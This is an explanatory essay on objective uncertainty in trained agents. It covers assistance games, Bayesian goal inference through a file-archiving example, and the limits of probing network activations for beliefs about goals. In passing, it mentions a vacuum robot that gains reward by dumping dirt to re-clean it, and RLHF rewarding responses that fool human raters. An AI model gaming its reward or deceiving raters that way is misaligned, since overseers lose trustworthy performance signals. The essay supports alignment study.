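# Decodable beliefs about goals and genuine objective uncertainty in trained agents

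## What it means for an agent to be uncertain about its objective

An artificial agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. Its designers usually fix an objective in advance, meaning a goal or a measure of success, and the agent picks the actions that score best on it. An agent is uncertain about its objective when it does not know which objective it ought to pursue and gives each of several candidates some probability. In theory, such an agent has a reason to ask questions, put off drastic steps and accept correction, which is why AI safety researchers study the idea. Researchers can often recover a probability distribution over a person's goals from the internal numbers of a trained neural network, but it is far from obvious that such a network is uncertain in the sense the theory requires.

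The original worry was that people state their objectives badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot, rewarded for cleaning up dirt, does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. That reward gives the robot no reason to treat its owner's protests as information about what the owner wanted, but the robot would have a reason if it treated the stated reward as evidence about the real one.

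### Assistance games

The standard formal model of this situation is the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant work toward one goal that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning; the newer name is now more common. It has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- two sets of actions, one for the person (A^H) and one for the assistant (A^R);
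- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which gives the probability of each next state after the two have acted;
- a set Θ of possible goal parameters, where one value θ encodes what the person wants;
- a single reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which both players share;
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the probabilities of the possible starting states and goals, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less.

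Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and of θ. The person sees θ and the assistant does not. At each step both see the current state, both act, and both see what the other did. The reward counts toward the assistant's score, but it is not among the things that the assistant's rule of action (its policy) may depend on. That policy takes in only past states and actions, so the assistant must learn about θ from what happens in the world and from what the person does. A pair of policies is good to the extent that it makes the expected sum of discounted rewards large:

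J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ) ].

The parameter θ can be anything that specifies the goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming task in which θ is the set of tests that the finished code should pass.

The assistant has a fixed aim, to maximise the person's reward, but it does not know what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose this arrangement because a robot that watched people in the morning and adopted their desires would want coffee for itself instead of helping them get some.

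Theorists had good grounds to hope that such an assistant would ask and learn. Because both players earn the same reward, the person gains by teaching and the assistant gains by learning, so designers don't have to write either behaviour into the rules. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the assistant, working alone, makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the assistant initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. If the person does this, an assistant that expects people to act as if alone learns only that θ is below 0.5. It puts the average at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this person.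 If the person instead makes one of each, and the assistant takes that as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 in the first round but gains 4.1 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that the best pair of policies need not include expert demonstration, meaning behaviour that would be optimal if no assistant existed.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their responses, discourages a model from asking clarifying questions or hedging because it trains for high ratings on single responses. It also, they say, rewards responses that merely fool the rater. In an assistance game, the assistant's score depends on the true reward, so it gains nothing by fooling the person but may gain a great deal from the person's answer to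 a question.

The same reasoning underlies the hope that the assistant will defer to the person, which means leaving decisions to them, including the decision to stop it. If the person knows θ and the assistant does not, the person's reaching for the switch is evidence that the assistant's plan is bad under the true θ. The off-switch game is a small model of this situation that gives the conditions under which the argument holds.

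### An assistant that handles files

A much smaller example is enough for most purposes. An assistant manages a batch of old files for someone who wants the whole batch either archived or deleted. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.7 for "archive" and 0.3 for "delete". The person sometimes opens a file and may tag it "keep". If they want the batch archived, they tag an opened file "keep" with probability 0.9. If they want it deleted, they still do so with probability 0.1, perhaps by mistake or for a reason specific to that file.

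The person opens one file and tags it "keep". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the tag under that goal and then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

P(archive | keep) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.955.

The revised probabilities, 0.955 for "archive" and 0.045 for "delete", are the assistant's posterior over goals. The arithmetic is simpler in odds, which start at 7 to 3 in favour of archiving. If, given the goal, the person decides about each file independently, each "keep" tag multiplies the odds by nine, and each opened file that the person leaves untagged divides them by nine.

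| Opened files so far | Odds, archive to delete | Probability of "archive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 : 3 | 0.700 |
| one tagged | 21 : 1 | 0.955 |
| two tagged | 189 : 1 | 0.995 |
| one untagged | 7 : 27 | 0.206 |
| one tagged, one untagged, in either order | 7 : 3 | 0.700 |

The 0.9 and the 0.1 are assumptions about the person, and the posterior is only as good as they are. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a poor assumption about the person leads a robot to pursue the wrong goal. A person and a robot stack blocks to make one of two shapes. At a certain point, only a block at the side suits the first shape, while a block at the side or on top suits the second equally well. The robot assumes that the person acts as if alone and picks evenly between equally good moves. A block at the side is then twice as likely under the first goal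 as under the second, so it raises a prior of b on the first shape to 2b/(1 + b). Suppose the person wants the first shape and the robot's prior on it is 0.3. Placing a block at the side is the most informative move available, but it raises the probability only to about 0.46, and the robot goes on to build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fisac find that this happens whenever the prior on the true goal is below one third, however rational the robot takes the person to be. A robot that expects the person to choose moves partly for what they convey treats the same block as a signal and settles on the right goal at once. An agent can therefore be uncertain about its objective, apply Bayes' rule correctly, and still be impossible to correct in time because its model of the person is too crude.

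### The person as part of the environment

An assistance game is hard to analyse because it has two players, and what is best for each depends on what the other does. The file example avoided this difficulty by fixing the person's policy in advance. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) proves that, for any fixed policy the person follows, finding the assistant's best reply is the same problem as a single-agent decision with a hidden variable. Laidlaw and colleagues build on this result.

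The construction goes as follows. Write the person's fixed policy as π_H(a^H | s, θ), the probability of each human action in a given state under a given goal. The person now behaves like any other part of the surroundings that follows a probabilistic rule. Take the pair (s, θ) as the full state of the world, with s in view and θ out of sight; θ never changes during play. When the assistant acts, the chance of each next state is an average over the things the person might do:

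P(s′ | s, θ, a^R) = Σ π_H(a^H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), summed over the person's actions a^H.

The reward averages in the same way, and the person's visible actions become observations that carry information about θ. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker who sees only part of the state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier reduced the full game, in which neither policy is fixed, to a POMDP for an imaginary coordinator who instructs both players. The version in which the person's policy is fixed is usually more relevant to a trained assistant, because training typically pairs the assistant with a given model of human behaviour.

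This reduction is useful because a decision-maker in a POMDP can discard the history and keep only its current probabilities for the hidden part of the state without losing anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, correspondingly, some optimal pair of policies in an assistance game depends only on the present state and the assistant's belief about θ. The file assistant need not remember whether the tagged file came before the untagged one, because both histories lead to 0.7, and the best course from there is the same if the files themselves are in the same condition. An agent that plays such a game well could therefore use a particular number as a complete summary of the evidence about its goal, and a researcher might reasonably look for that number inside it.

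Asking a question also becomes an action with drawbacks and an expected benefit. Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2020 paper, illustrated this on the podcast TalkRL with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. The robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. It can plan to make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie. Shah contrasted this with a system in which one part learns what people want and a separate part then acts on it. The acting part cannot plan around an answer it does not yet have. The learning part has no information about which questions will matter, so it may ask Alice about preferences irrelevant to the pie, such as where she would like to hide if aliens landed.

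Under the same reduction, the objective has no special status in the mathematics. To the assistant, θ is a fact about the world that it cannot see, like the location of a lost key. The only difference is that the reward depends directly on θ. An agent can represent θ in the same way it represents the key's location.

### Activations and probes

All of this describes an agent that plays optimally. Shah said on TalkRL that the paper was about whether the optimal agent is the one people would want, not how to obtain it in practice. Engineers obtain agents by training neural networks, and no programmer writes a probability such as 0.7 into a trained network. Training adjusts the network until its outputs score well, and very different internal computations can produce the same outputs.

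Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to the sums, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The weights are fixed after training, but the numbers in the lists, called activations, vary with the input. When the file assistant reads a "keep" tag, perhaps thousands of activations change, and none is labeled with what it represents.

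A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from these activations. To build one for the file assistant, a researcher would run many sessions, record one layer's activations after each opened file, and label each record with whether the person in that session wanted the files archived. The simplest kind of probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The researcher trains the probe on some of the sessions, without changing the assistant's network, and tests it on the rest. If the probe predicts accurately in the test sessions, the quantity is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations, whether or not the network uses it.

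Such a probe can return a probability even though every session it learned from had a definite goal. About 95.5 per cent of the sessions that open with a single "keep" tag belong to people who want their files archived. If the training loss suitably penalises misplaced confidence, and the probe can tell these sessions from others, it does best by answering 0.955 for all of them. The researcher could also train the probe directly on the posterior from Bayes' rule. Either way, a single reading of 0.7 is weak evidence about the activations, because a probe that ignored them could match the prior by answering 0.7 every time. Stronger evidence would be a reading that starts at 0.7, rises to 0.955 after a "keep" tag and falls back to 0.7 when the person leaves the next file untagged.

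That result fits several explanations. The assistant may be 70 per cent sure that it should archive the files, and so hesitate before deleting any. But a network that had learned only to predict which files people tag could use the same number without having any goal for the files. The network may also only keep a tally of tagged and untagged files, which the probe converts into a probability. Or it may compute the probability but act only on the likelier goal, so that it archives as readily at 0.7 as at 0.995. These explanations can all fit the same probe readings, but they differ on what the assistant would do if its 0.7 became 0.995 while "archive" remained the likelier goal throughout.

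## Why predicting people is enough to make their goals decodable

The least demanding of these explanations is that the network predicts which files people tag and has no aim for the files at all. It doesn't depend on coincidence. Under fairly mild conditions, a network that predicts people well will have activations from which a probe can recover a posterior over their goals, because good prediction depends on that posterior. This is the byproduct argument, and it has four premises:

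1. People with different goals act differently at least some of the time, and the training data include people with different goals.
2. Training penalises the network according to the probability it gave to what the person actually did, usually by the negative logarithm of that probability. The average penalty is lowest when the network gives each action its true probability in the light of the history so far.
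3. That true probability is an average over the possible goals, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If h is the history and s the present state, then P(a^H | h) = Σ π_H(a^H | s, θ) · P(θ | h), summed over the goals θ.
4. The network computes its prediction from its activations, so the activations contain whatever information the prediction contains.

A good predictor's activations therefore carry at least as much information about the posterior as its predictions do. None of the premises is about whether the network has goals of its own.

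In the file example, let p be the posterior probability of "archive" and q the probability that the person tags the next file they open. Then

q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Rearranging gives p = 1.25q − 0.125, so a probe that can read q needs only one weight and one constant to recover p. The correct prediction starts at 0.66, rises to 0.864 after a tagged file, and returns to 0.66 if the person leaves the next file untagged. The probe therefore outputs 0.7, then 0.955, then 0.7 again, even if the network only forecasts tags.

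The relation is linear only for the probability itself. Many networks, including language models, compute something closer to its logarithm and convert it to a probability at the end, so a simple probe on the last layer may recover p only approximately.

### What the next action leaves open

A single prediction determines the posterior when there are two goals and two possible actions, but it may not when there are more goals. For example, some people might want to decide file by file, and tag half of the files they open. An observer who is evenly split between "archive" and "delete" and one who is sure of "file by file" should then both give a probability of 0.5 that the person tags the next file. But the probability that the person tags both of the next two files is 0.41 for the first observer (the average of 0.9² and 0.1²) and 0.25 for the second.

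Training on the next action alone still favours a network that keeps these two beliefs separate. If the person tags the next file, the correct probability that they will tag the one after it is 0.82 in the split case and 0.5 in the other. A network that merged the two beliefs would get at least one of those predictions wrong.

Forecasts of the whole future determine the posterior over goals exactly, provided that no goal's pattern of behaviour is a weighted combination of other goals' patterns. In the file example, people decide about each file independently, so a long enough run of files always meets this condition if each goal has a different tagging rate. Prediction can't determine how to divide probability between goals that lead to identical behaviour. For example, someone who wants the batch deleted but thinks "keep" marks a file for deletion will tag nine files in ten, just like someone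 who wants the batch archived. A predictor can't distinguish these two people, although a good assistant should treat them in opposite ways.

A theorem supports this reasoning for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. To predict each next step as well as possible, that memory must hold all the information from the past that helps predict the entire future. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) takes this result from computational mechanics, a theory of what optimal prediction requires. Transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, can look back at earlier inputs whenever they make a prediction, so it is less clear what they must hold at any one point. Shai and colleagues proposed that the same information would be present across a transformer's layers, and tested the idea.

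### Belief states in trained transformers

Their training data came from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a few hidden states, moves among them at random, and emits a symbol with each move. An observer who sees only the symbols can maintain a belief state, which is the posterior over the hidden states. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief state is

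η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. A person with a fixed goal is the special case in which the hidden state never changes, and the formula then reduces to the file assistant's calculation.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the output of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief state is the set of probabilities an observer assigns to the hidden states. It can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the process is in one particular state. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear regression to predict the correct belief states from the transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers to which each layer adds its results. In the final layer, they found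 the same fractal in a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional activations.

Regression can impose a shape on data that lack it, so the controls matter. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when the researchers fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

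But Mess3 has the same limitation as the file example. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that its belief states are a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, so no linear probe can distinguish a network that represents beliefs from one that represents only its next prediction. A second process in the 2024 paper does separate the two. It emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both, and it has 36 distinct belief states, many of which imply the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations of these belief states matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where R² is the share of variation accounted for and 1 is a perfect match. They matched the distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer had therefore kept information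 that it would need only later. No single layer held all of this information, and the regression worked only on the activations of all the layers together.

The experiment used processes with three to five hidden states. It found that the beliefs were linearly readable, but the theory does not guarantee this. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also did not test whether their networks carry out Bayesian updates. Inferring this from the regression would be the readout fallacy, which mistakes what a decoder can compute for what the network computes. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), proposes and tests a theory of how attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier positions, alters the ideal updates.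 A probe may therefore find a distorted posterior even in a network that predicts well.

### From hidden states to goals

The hidden states in these processes are abstract labels, but a goal can also be a hidden state. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) had already applied a similar idea to goals by training a network, ToMnet, to predict what simulated agents would do next from their past behavior. If an agent had once gone out of its way to reach a distant object, ToMnet confidently predicted that it would do so again. Its predictions were less confident when the agent had taken the nearest object, which is weaker evidence of a preference.

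The closest test of the byproduct argument is a Google paper by Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They recorded expert agents walking around a small grid and stepping on coloured cells in an order that depended on the task. They then trained a six-layer transformer to predict each agent's next move and, as a secondary aim, its next observation. The recordings contained no rewards or goal labels. A linear probe identified which of four subgoals the agent was pursuing with about 30 per cent accuracy in the early layers and about 50 per cent in the middle of the network, compared with roughly 25 per cent for guessing. The probe's probabilities concentrated on the correct subgoal as the agent made more moves. Even an ideal observer would make mistakes, because an agent's first few steps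 often suit several destinations.

Probe accuracy also fell near the output in the networks trained longest. This fits Shai and colleagues' finding that a network can drop distinctions before its last layer if they are not needed for the next prediction.

The argument extends to several people at once. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained small transformers on sequences produced by two simple simulated agents, each reacting to the other. Linear probes recovered a separate belief about each agent's hidden state, with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence, the predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those Bayes' rule required. The networks therefore use the beliefs that the probes find, but only to predict, because they can't take actions such as deleting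 files or asking a person a question.

### Networks pretrained on human text

Language models satisfy the premises well. Their training text comes from vast numbers of people with different aims, who often don't state them. Shai and colleagues observe that a model trained on many users has to infer from context both which user it is dealing with and that user's current state. A user's identity is fixed and hidden, like θ in an assistance game. The premises would hold equally well for a Minecraft assistant pretrained to predict human players' moves.

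Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six openly available language models of this kind, the largest with about nine billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of these processes were newly designed, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The language models received no further training and had to infer the pattern from the sequence itself. At the best layers, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief than the correct next-letter probabilities did. As in the work of Ehrlich and colleagues, replacing one belief with another moved the models' predictions towards those implied by the new belief.

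Some of that accuracy probably comes from a record of recent letters in the activations rather than from a posterior. The researchers also fed the models simplified sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before it. Probes for the full process's belief, computed from the last few letters, still scored surprisingly well for three of the four families. A good record of recent letters is apparently enough for a fairly high score, and a network can use one to predict tolerably well without any posterior. On average, the largest model predicted about as accurately as a simple predictor that looks back only four or so letters, although the model's activations contained information that would have supported better predictions.

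Natural language is also far more complicated than any of these processes. Shai and colleagues expect its belief states to have more dimensions than a residual stream can hold, which would force a model to compress them. So the byproduct argument does not guarantee that a probe can recover every goal a person might have. It applies best to goals that affect a large share of what people write, likely including whether they want their files archived or deleted.

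### Agents trained only on reward

An agent trained only on reward has less need to track the posterior. Suppose the file assistant learns purely from whether it treated the batch correctly, and the person will open one more file before it must choose between archiving and deleting. If the person has opened one file and tagged it, the probability of "archive" is 0.955. If they have opened two and tagged both, it is 0.995. Archiving is the better choice in both cases even if the last file goes untagged, because the probability then falls only to 0.7 or 0.955. The assistant can therefore treat the two histories alike without losing reward. A network trained to predict tags must distinguish them, because the correct probabilities that the next file will be tagged are 0.864 and 0.896.

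The evidence that training on reward sorts information in this way comes from *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022), which tracked recurrent networks as they learned to estimate the future reward of each action. The networks' hidden states came to share more information with beliefs about variables relevant to control, and less with beliefs about irrelevant ones. If that holds generally, an agent trained only on reward would tend to lose a posterior over goals that made no difference to its actions. Decoding such a posterior from that agent would therefore be stronger evidence that it affects action than decoding one from a pretrained language model.

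Some tasks do require the full posterior for action. A standard example is the two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. The best player sometimes tries the machine that looks worse because it has been tried less often, so the choice depends on the number of wins and losses on each machine. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and, using reward alone, on four bandit tasks. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had new hidden parameters, which the networks had to learn about within the episode. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent, which makes the best possible use of the evidence at every step.

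Mikulik and colleagues then compared the networks' internal states with those of the Bayes-optimal agent. They learned mappings in both directions and checked whether the outputs still agreed after the translation. The Bayes-optimal agent could reproduce the networks' computations well, but the reverse was not always true. The networks probably stored more than they needed, since training rewarded good behaviour and did nothing to remove surplus information. For example, a Bayes-optimal predictor of coin flips is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, whereas a trained network may keep the order.

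In the bandit tasks, the decoder often mapped the memory states of untrained networks to Bayes-optimal states about as accurately as it did those of trained networks. This makes a decoded posterior weaker evidence that the agent computes it, even if the agent was trained on reward. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that a large recurrent network with random weights gives almost every history a distinct memory state, from which a flexible decoder can compute the posterior itself. Their decoder was a neural network with three hidden layers, so the result does not carry over directly to linear probes.

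*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of reward and prediction more directly. It compared agents trained only on reward with agents of nearly the same design whose memory learned only by predicting upcoming observations and rewards. In one task, the agent moved a cart and had to infer from noisy feedback whether the hidden goal was to the left or right. Both kinds of agent came close to the best possible score, but the predictive agents' states matched the Bayes-optimal beliefs much more closely. The pattern was similar in most other tasks. Also training the memory on reward did not improve the match, so Kuo and colleagues attribute the belief-like states largely to prediction.

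Even so, the part of the predictive agents that picked actions took the learned belief as its input, and in one task this made a large difference. In that task, one of ten slot machines paid well, and an eleventh paid little but revealed which machine that was. Agents trained only on reward learned to try the eleventh machine but did not consistently play the one it revealed, while the predictive agents learned the best strategy.

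### How much a decoded posterior counts for

By the byproduct argument, a probe would probably find a posterior over goals in a network that predicts people well, whether or not the network's own choices depend on it. Finding one is therefore weak evidence that those choices do depend on it. The network may still use the posterior, because a belief that arises from prediction can go on to guide action.

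A successful probe is only weak evidence that a pretrained network's choices depend on the posterior. If a probe succeeded on 95 per cent of pretrained networks whose choices depend on the posterior and 90 per cent of those whose choices do not, then by Bayes' rule, success would raise a 50 per cent probability of dependence only to about 51 per cent. For agents trained only on reward, if the second rate were 40 per cent instead of 90, success would raise the probability from 50 per cent to about 70, and failure would lower it to about 8. These success rates are only illustrative, and the 40 per cent rate would be higher if the probe were flexible enough to succeed on an untrained network.

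## What a successful probe shows, and whose uncertainty it measures

Even when a probe works well, the probability it returns may not be the agent's own. *Conditional probing* (2021) defines a probe as a function from activations to probabilities over a set of labels, and the researcher chooses the labels. If the labels are people's true goals, a well-trained probe returns the proportion of sessions with those activations in which the person had each goal, such as the 0.955 after one tag. This is the probability the researcher should give each goal after seeing the activations, and the agent may be much more or much less certain.

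Suppose the file assistant stores only its best guess and nothing about the strength of the evidence. After the person has opened two files, it stores "archive" unless they left both untagged. An ideal observer would give "archive" a probability of 0.995 after two tags and 0.7 after one tag and one omission, but the assistant's activations are the same in both cases. Of all the people for whom it stores "archive", 92.4 per cent want the batch archived, so a well-trained probe returns 0.924 whenever the assistant stores "archive". The assistant itself does not represent this probability and treats its guess as certain.

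The probe's accuracy would not reveal this. The probe identifies the right goal in 93.6 per cent of sessions, and it would do so equally often if the assistant stored the full posterior, because the likelier goal would be the same.

A researcher who knows the prior and the tagging rates can instead compute the ideal posterior for every history and train the probe to match it. For the best-guess assistant, this probe should still output 0.924, the average of the ideal posteriors in those sessions, but its error now reflects only information missing from the activations. A probe trained on goal labels makes some error even when the activations hold the exact posterior, because two tags do not prove that a person wants the files archived. The label-trained probe's average logarithmic loss for the best-guess assistant is 0.234, of which 0.161 would remain under the exact posterior. A probe trained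 on the ideal posterior has a loss of 0.073, the difference between those two figures.

The agent's own posterior may also differ from the ideal one. Suppose an assistant in effect takes the tagging rates to be 0.8 and 0.2 rather than 0.9 and 0.1. One tag then multiplies its odds by four instead of nine, so its probability for "archive" is 0.903 when the ideal observer's is 0.955. If the activations hold the logarithm of the assistant's odds, a simple probe can rescale and shift that value until it returns 0.955, which hides the assistant's underconfidence by correcting it. To find the assistant's own confidence, the researcher has to look at what the assistant does with the evidence.

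### Controls for what the probe learns by itself

A flexible probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, with little help from the structure of the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to recover parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same probes on those tags. Random tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

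| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large one is nearly as good at memorising arbitrarily assigned tags. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

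A matching control for the file assistant would assign a random goal to each possible history and train the same probe on those labels. Opening ten files can produce 1,024 histories. If the probe did almost as well on the random goals, it would probably be memorising histories, and we could learn little from its success on the real goals about how the assistant organises its evidence.

Control tasks also have drawbacks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random version is nothing like natural language, because a word such as "love" always gets the same tag, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb. It also objects that the best model for the random version would only memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones.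 That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest among the methods compared, although the paper's other tests had ranked the method best at not learning the task itself. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe, since the activations may already contain what the control task requires.

Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents high selectivity as evidence that a representation encodes the property. Researchers now also adapt the controls to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore compares them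 with control probes trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls. Probes for an agent's uncertainty need a similar check. Evidence about a person's goal accumulates during a session, so a probe could seem to track confidence when it only tracks how many files the person has opened.

### Information that the task does not need

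These controls concern how much of the success is due to the probe, but a network can also hold information that it has no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only past-tense sentences during training, so tense could not help them. The researchers then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in different tenses. In one design, the probe's accuracy was 82.8 per cent for networks trained only on the past tense and 82.9 per cent for those trained on mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

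Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with, which are lists of numbers that represent words. With random embeddings instead, accuracy in that design fell to about 63 or 64 per cent, whichever sentences the network had trained on. That was still above chance, so the pretrained embeddings were not the only source.

An artificial task isolated the effect further. Networks compared the first letters of two strings of a's and b's, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks did the main task equally well but retained less information about the "c".

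The role of the embeddings matters for assistants built on pretrained language models because, by the byproduct argument, pretraining probably leaves a posterior over goals in the activations. That posterior may survive later training on a task that does not need it. To check for this, a researcher could adapt Ravichander and colleagues' experiment by training one assistant only with people who want their files archived and another with a mixture of people, then probing both on the mixture. If the probes did equally well, the need to tell people apart during training would not explain their success.

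### The readout fallacy

Neuroscientists have long debated the same inference about brains. People and animals often weigh evidence by its reliability, as Bayes' rule recommends, but it is unclear whether their neurons compute with probability distributions. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021) point out in *Representations of uncertainty* that the best action is a function of what the agent has observed, so a system could learn that function directly without computing a posterior. The file assistant, for example, could learn a table that pairs every list of tags with an action.

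Experiments with artificial networks seemed to support the view that networks represent probabilities. In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) trained ordinary networks by simple error correction and found that they performed near-optimal inference in nine tasks commonly used to study perception. They also reported that the networks had developed a new kind of probabilistic population code, a pattern of activity across many units that represents a probability distribution. To test whether what a network had learned could be reused, they trained one to estimate a quantity from two cues, froze its hidden layer and attached that layer to a larger network that received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, apparently because the frozen layer supplied information about the uncertainty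 left by the first two.

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, show that this test cannot support the conclusion. They describe a "copycat" network whose hidden layer copies its inputs. A larger network attached to this layer would do equally well, because the inputs contain everything needed to compute the posterior. They call the mistake the readout fallacy. The copycat version of the file assistant stores the complete list of tags. After ten files there are 1,024 possible lists but only 11 possible posteriors, because the order of the tags doesn't affect the posterior. A flexible probe could compute the posterior from the list, and the posterior would appear to have been stored there.

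Kalburge and Lengyel therefore require two properties. A representation is sufficient if it keeps everything in the inputs that bears on the posterior, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. The copycat is sufficient but not minimal. Let X be the inputs, z the hidden quantity and r the representation. The ideal representation is then the one that

minimises I(X; r), subject to I(z; X | r) ≤ α.

The first term is the information that the representation shares with the inputs. The second is the information about z that the inputs add once r is known, and α is its upper limit. This is an information bottleneck, a standard way to describe compression that keeps the relevant information. Shared information is hard to estimate in neural networks, so Kalburge and Lengyel measured how well probes could extract it and called the result a functional information bottleneck. They trained one probe to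 match the ideal posterior and another to reconstruct the inputs. If a network computes a posterior and discards other information about the inputs, the posterior probe should do well and the input probe badly.

They also distinguish strong from weak probabilistic representations. A strong representation irreversibly discards whatever is irrelevant to the posterior. A weak one may also keep the inputs, as long as a linear readout can extract the posterior and ignore the rest. If an assistant had a strong representation, no probe could recover the order of the tags. If it had a weak one, a probe might recover the order, but a weighted sum of activations would still give the posterior.

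Kalburge and Lengyel used three tasks for which they could calculate the ideal posterior. In cue combination, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond to the same hidden quantity, and the network estimates it from their firing. In coordinate transformation, each group responds to a different quantity, and the network estimates the sum. The overall strength of each group's response varies from trial to trial, which changes how reliable the response is. In Kalman filtering, a recurrent network tracks a changing quantity from 40 measurements with an unknown level of noise. Kalburge and Lengyel trained all these networks to minimise squared error, then compared them with copycats and with hand-built networks that encoded only the ideal posterior.

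| Task | Recovery of the posterior | Compression of the inputs | Linear readout of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | Satisfactory | Little or no more than in the copycat | Good, but equally good for the copycat |
| Coordinate transformation | Satisfactory | Little or no more than in the copycat | Better than for the copycat, worse than for the ideal code |
| Kalman filtering | Worse than for either comparison | Partial, and less than in the ideal filter | Little evidence |

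The networks' estimates were close to Bayes-optimal throughout. They achieved this mostly by re-encoding their inputs. In coordinate transformation, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes was also not significantly smaller after training than before, so even the partial linear code may not have come from training.

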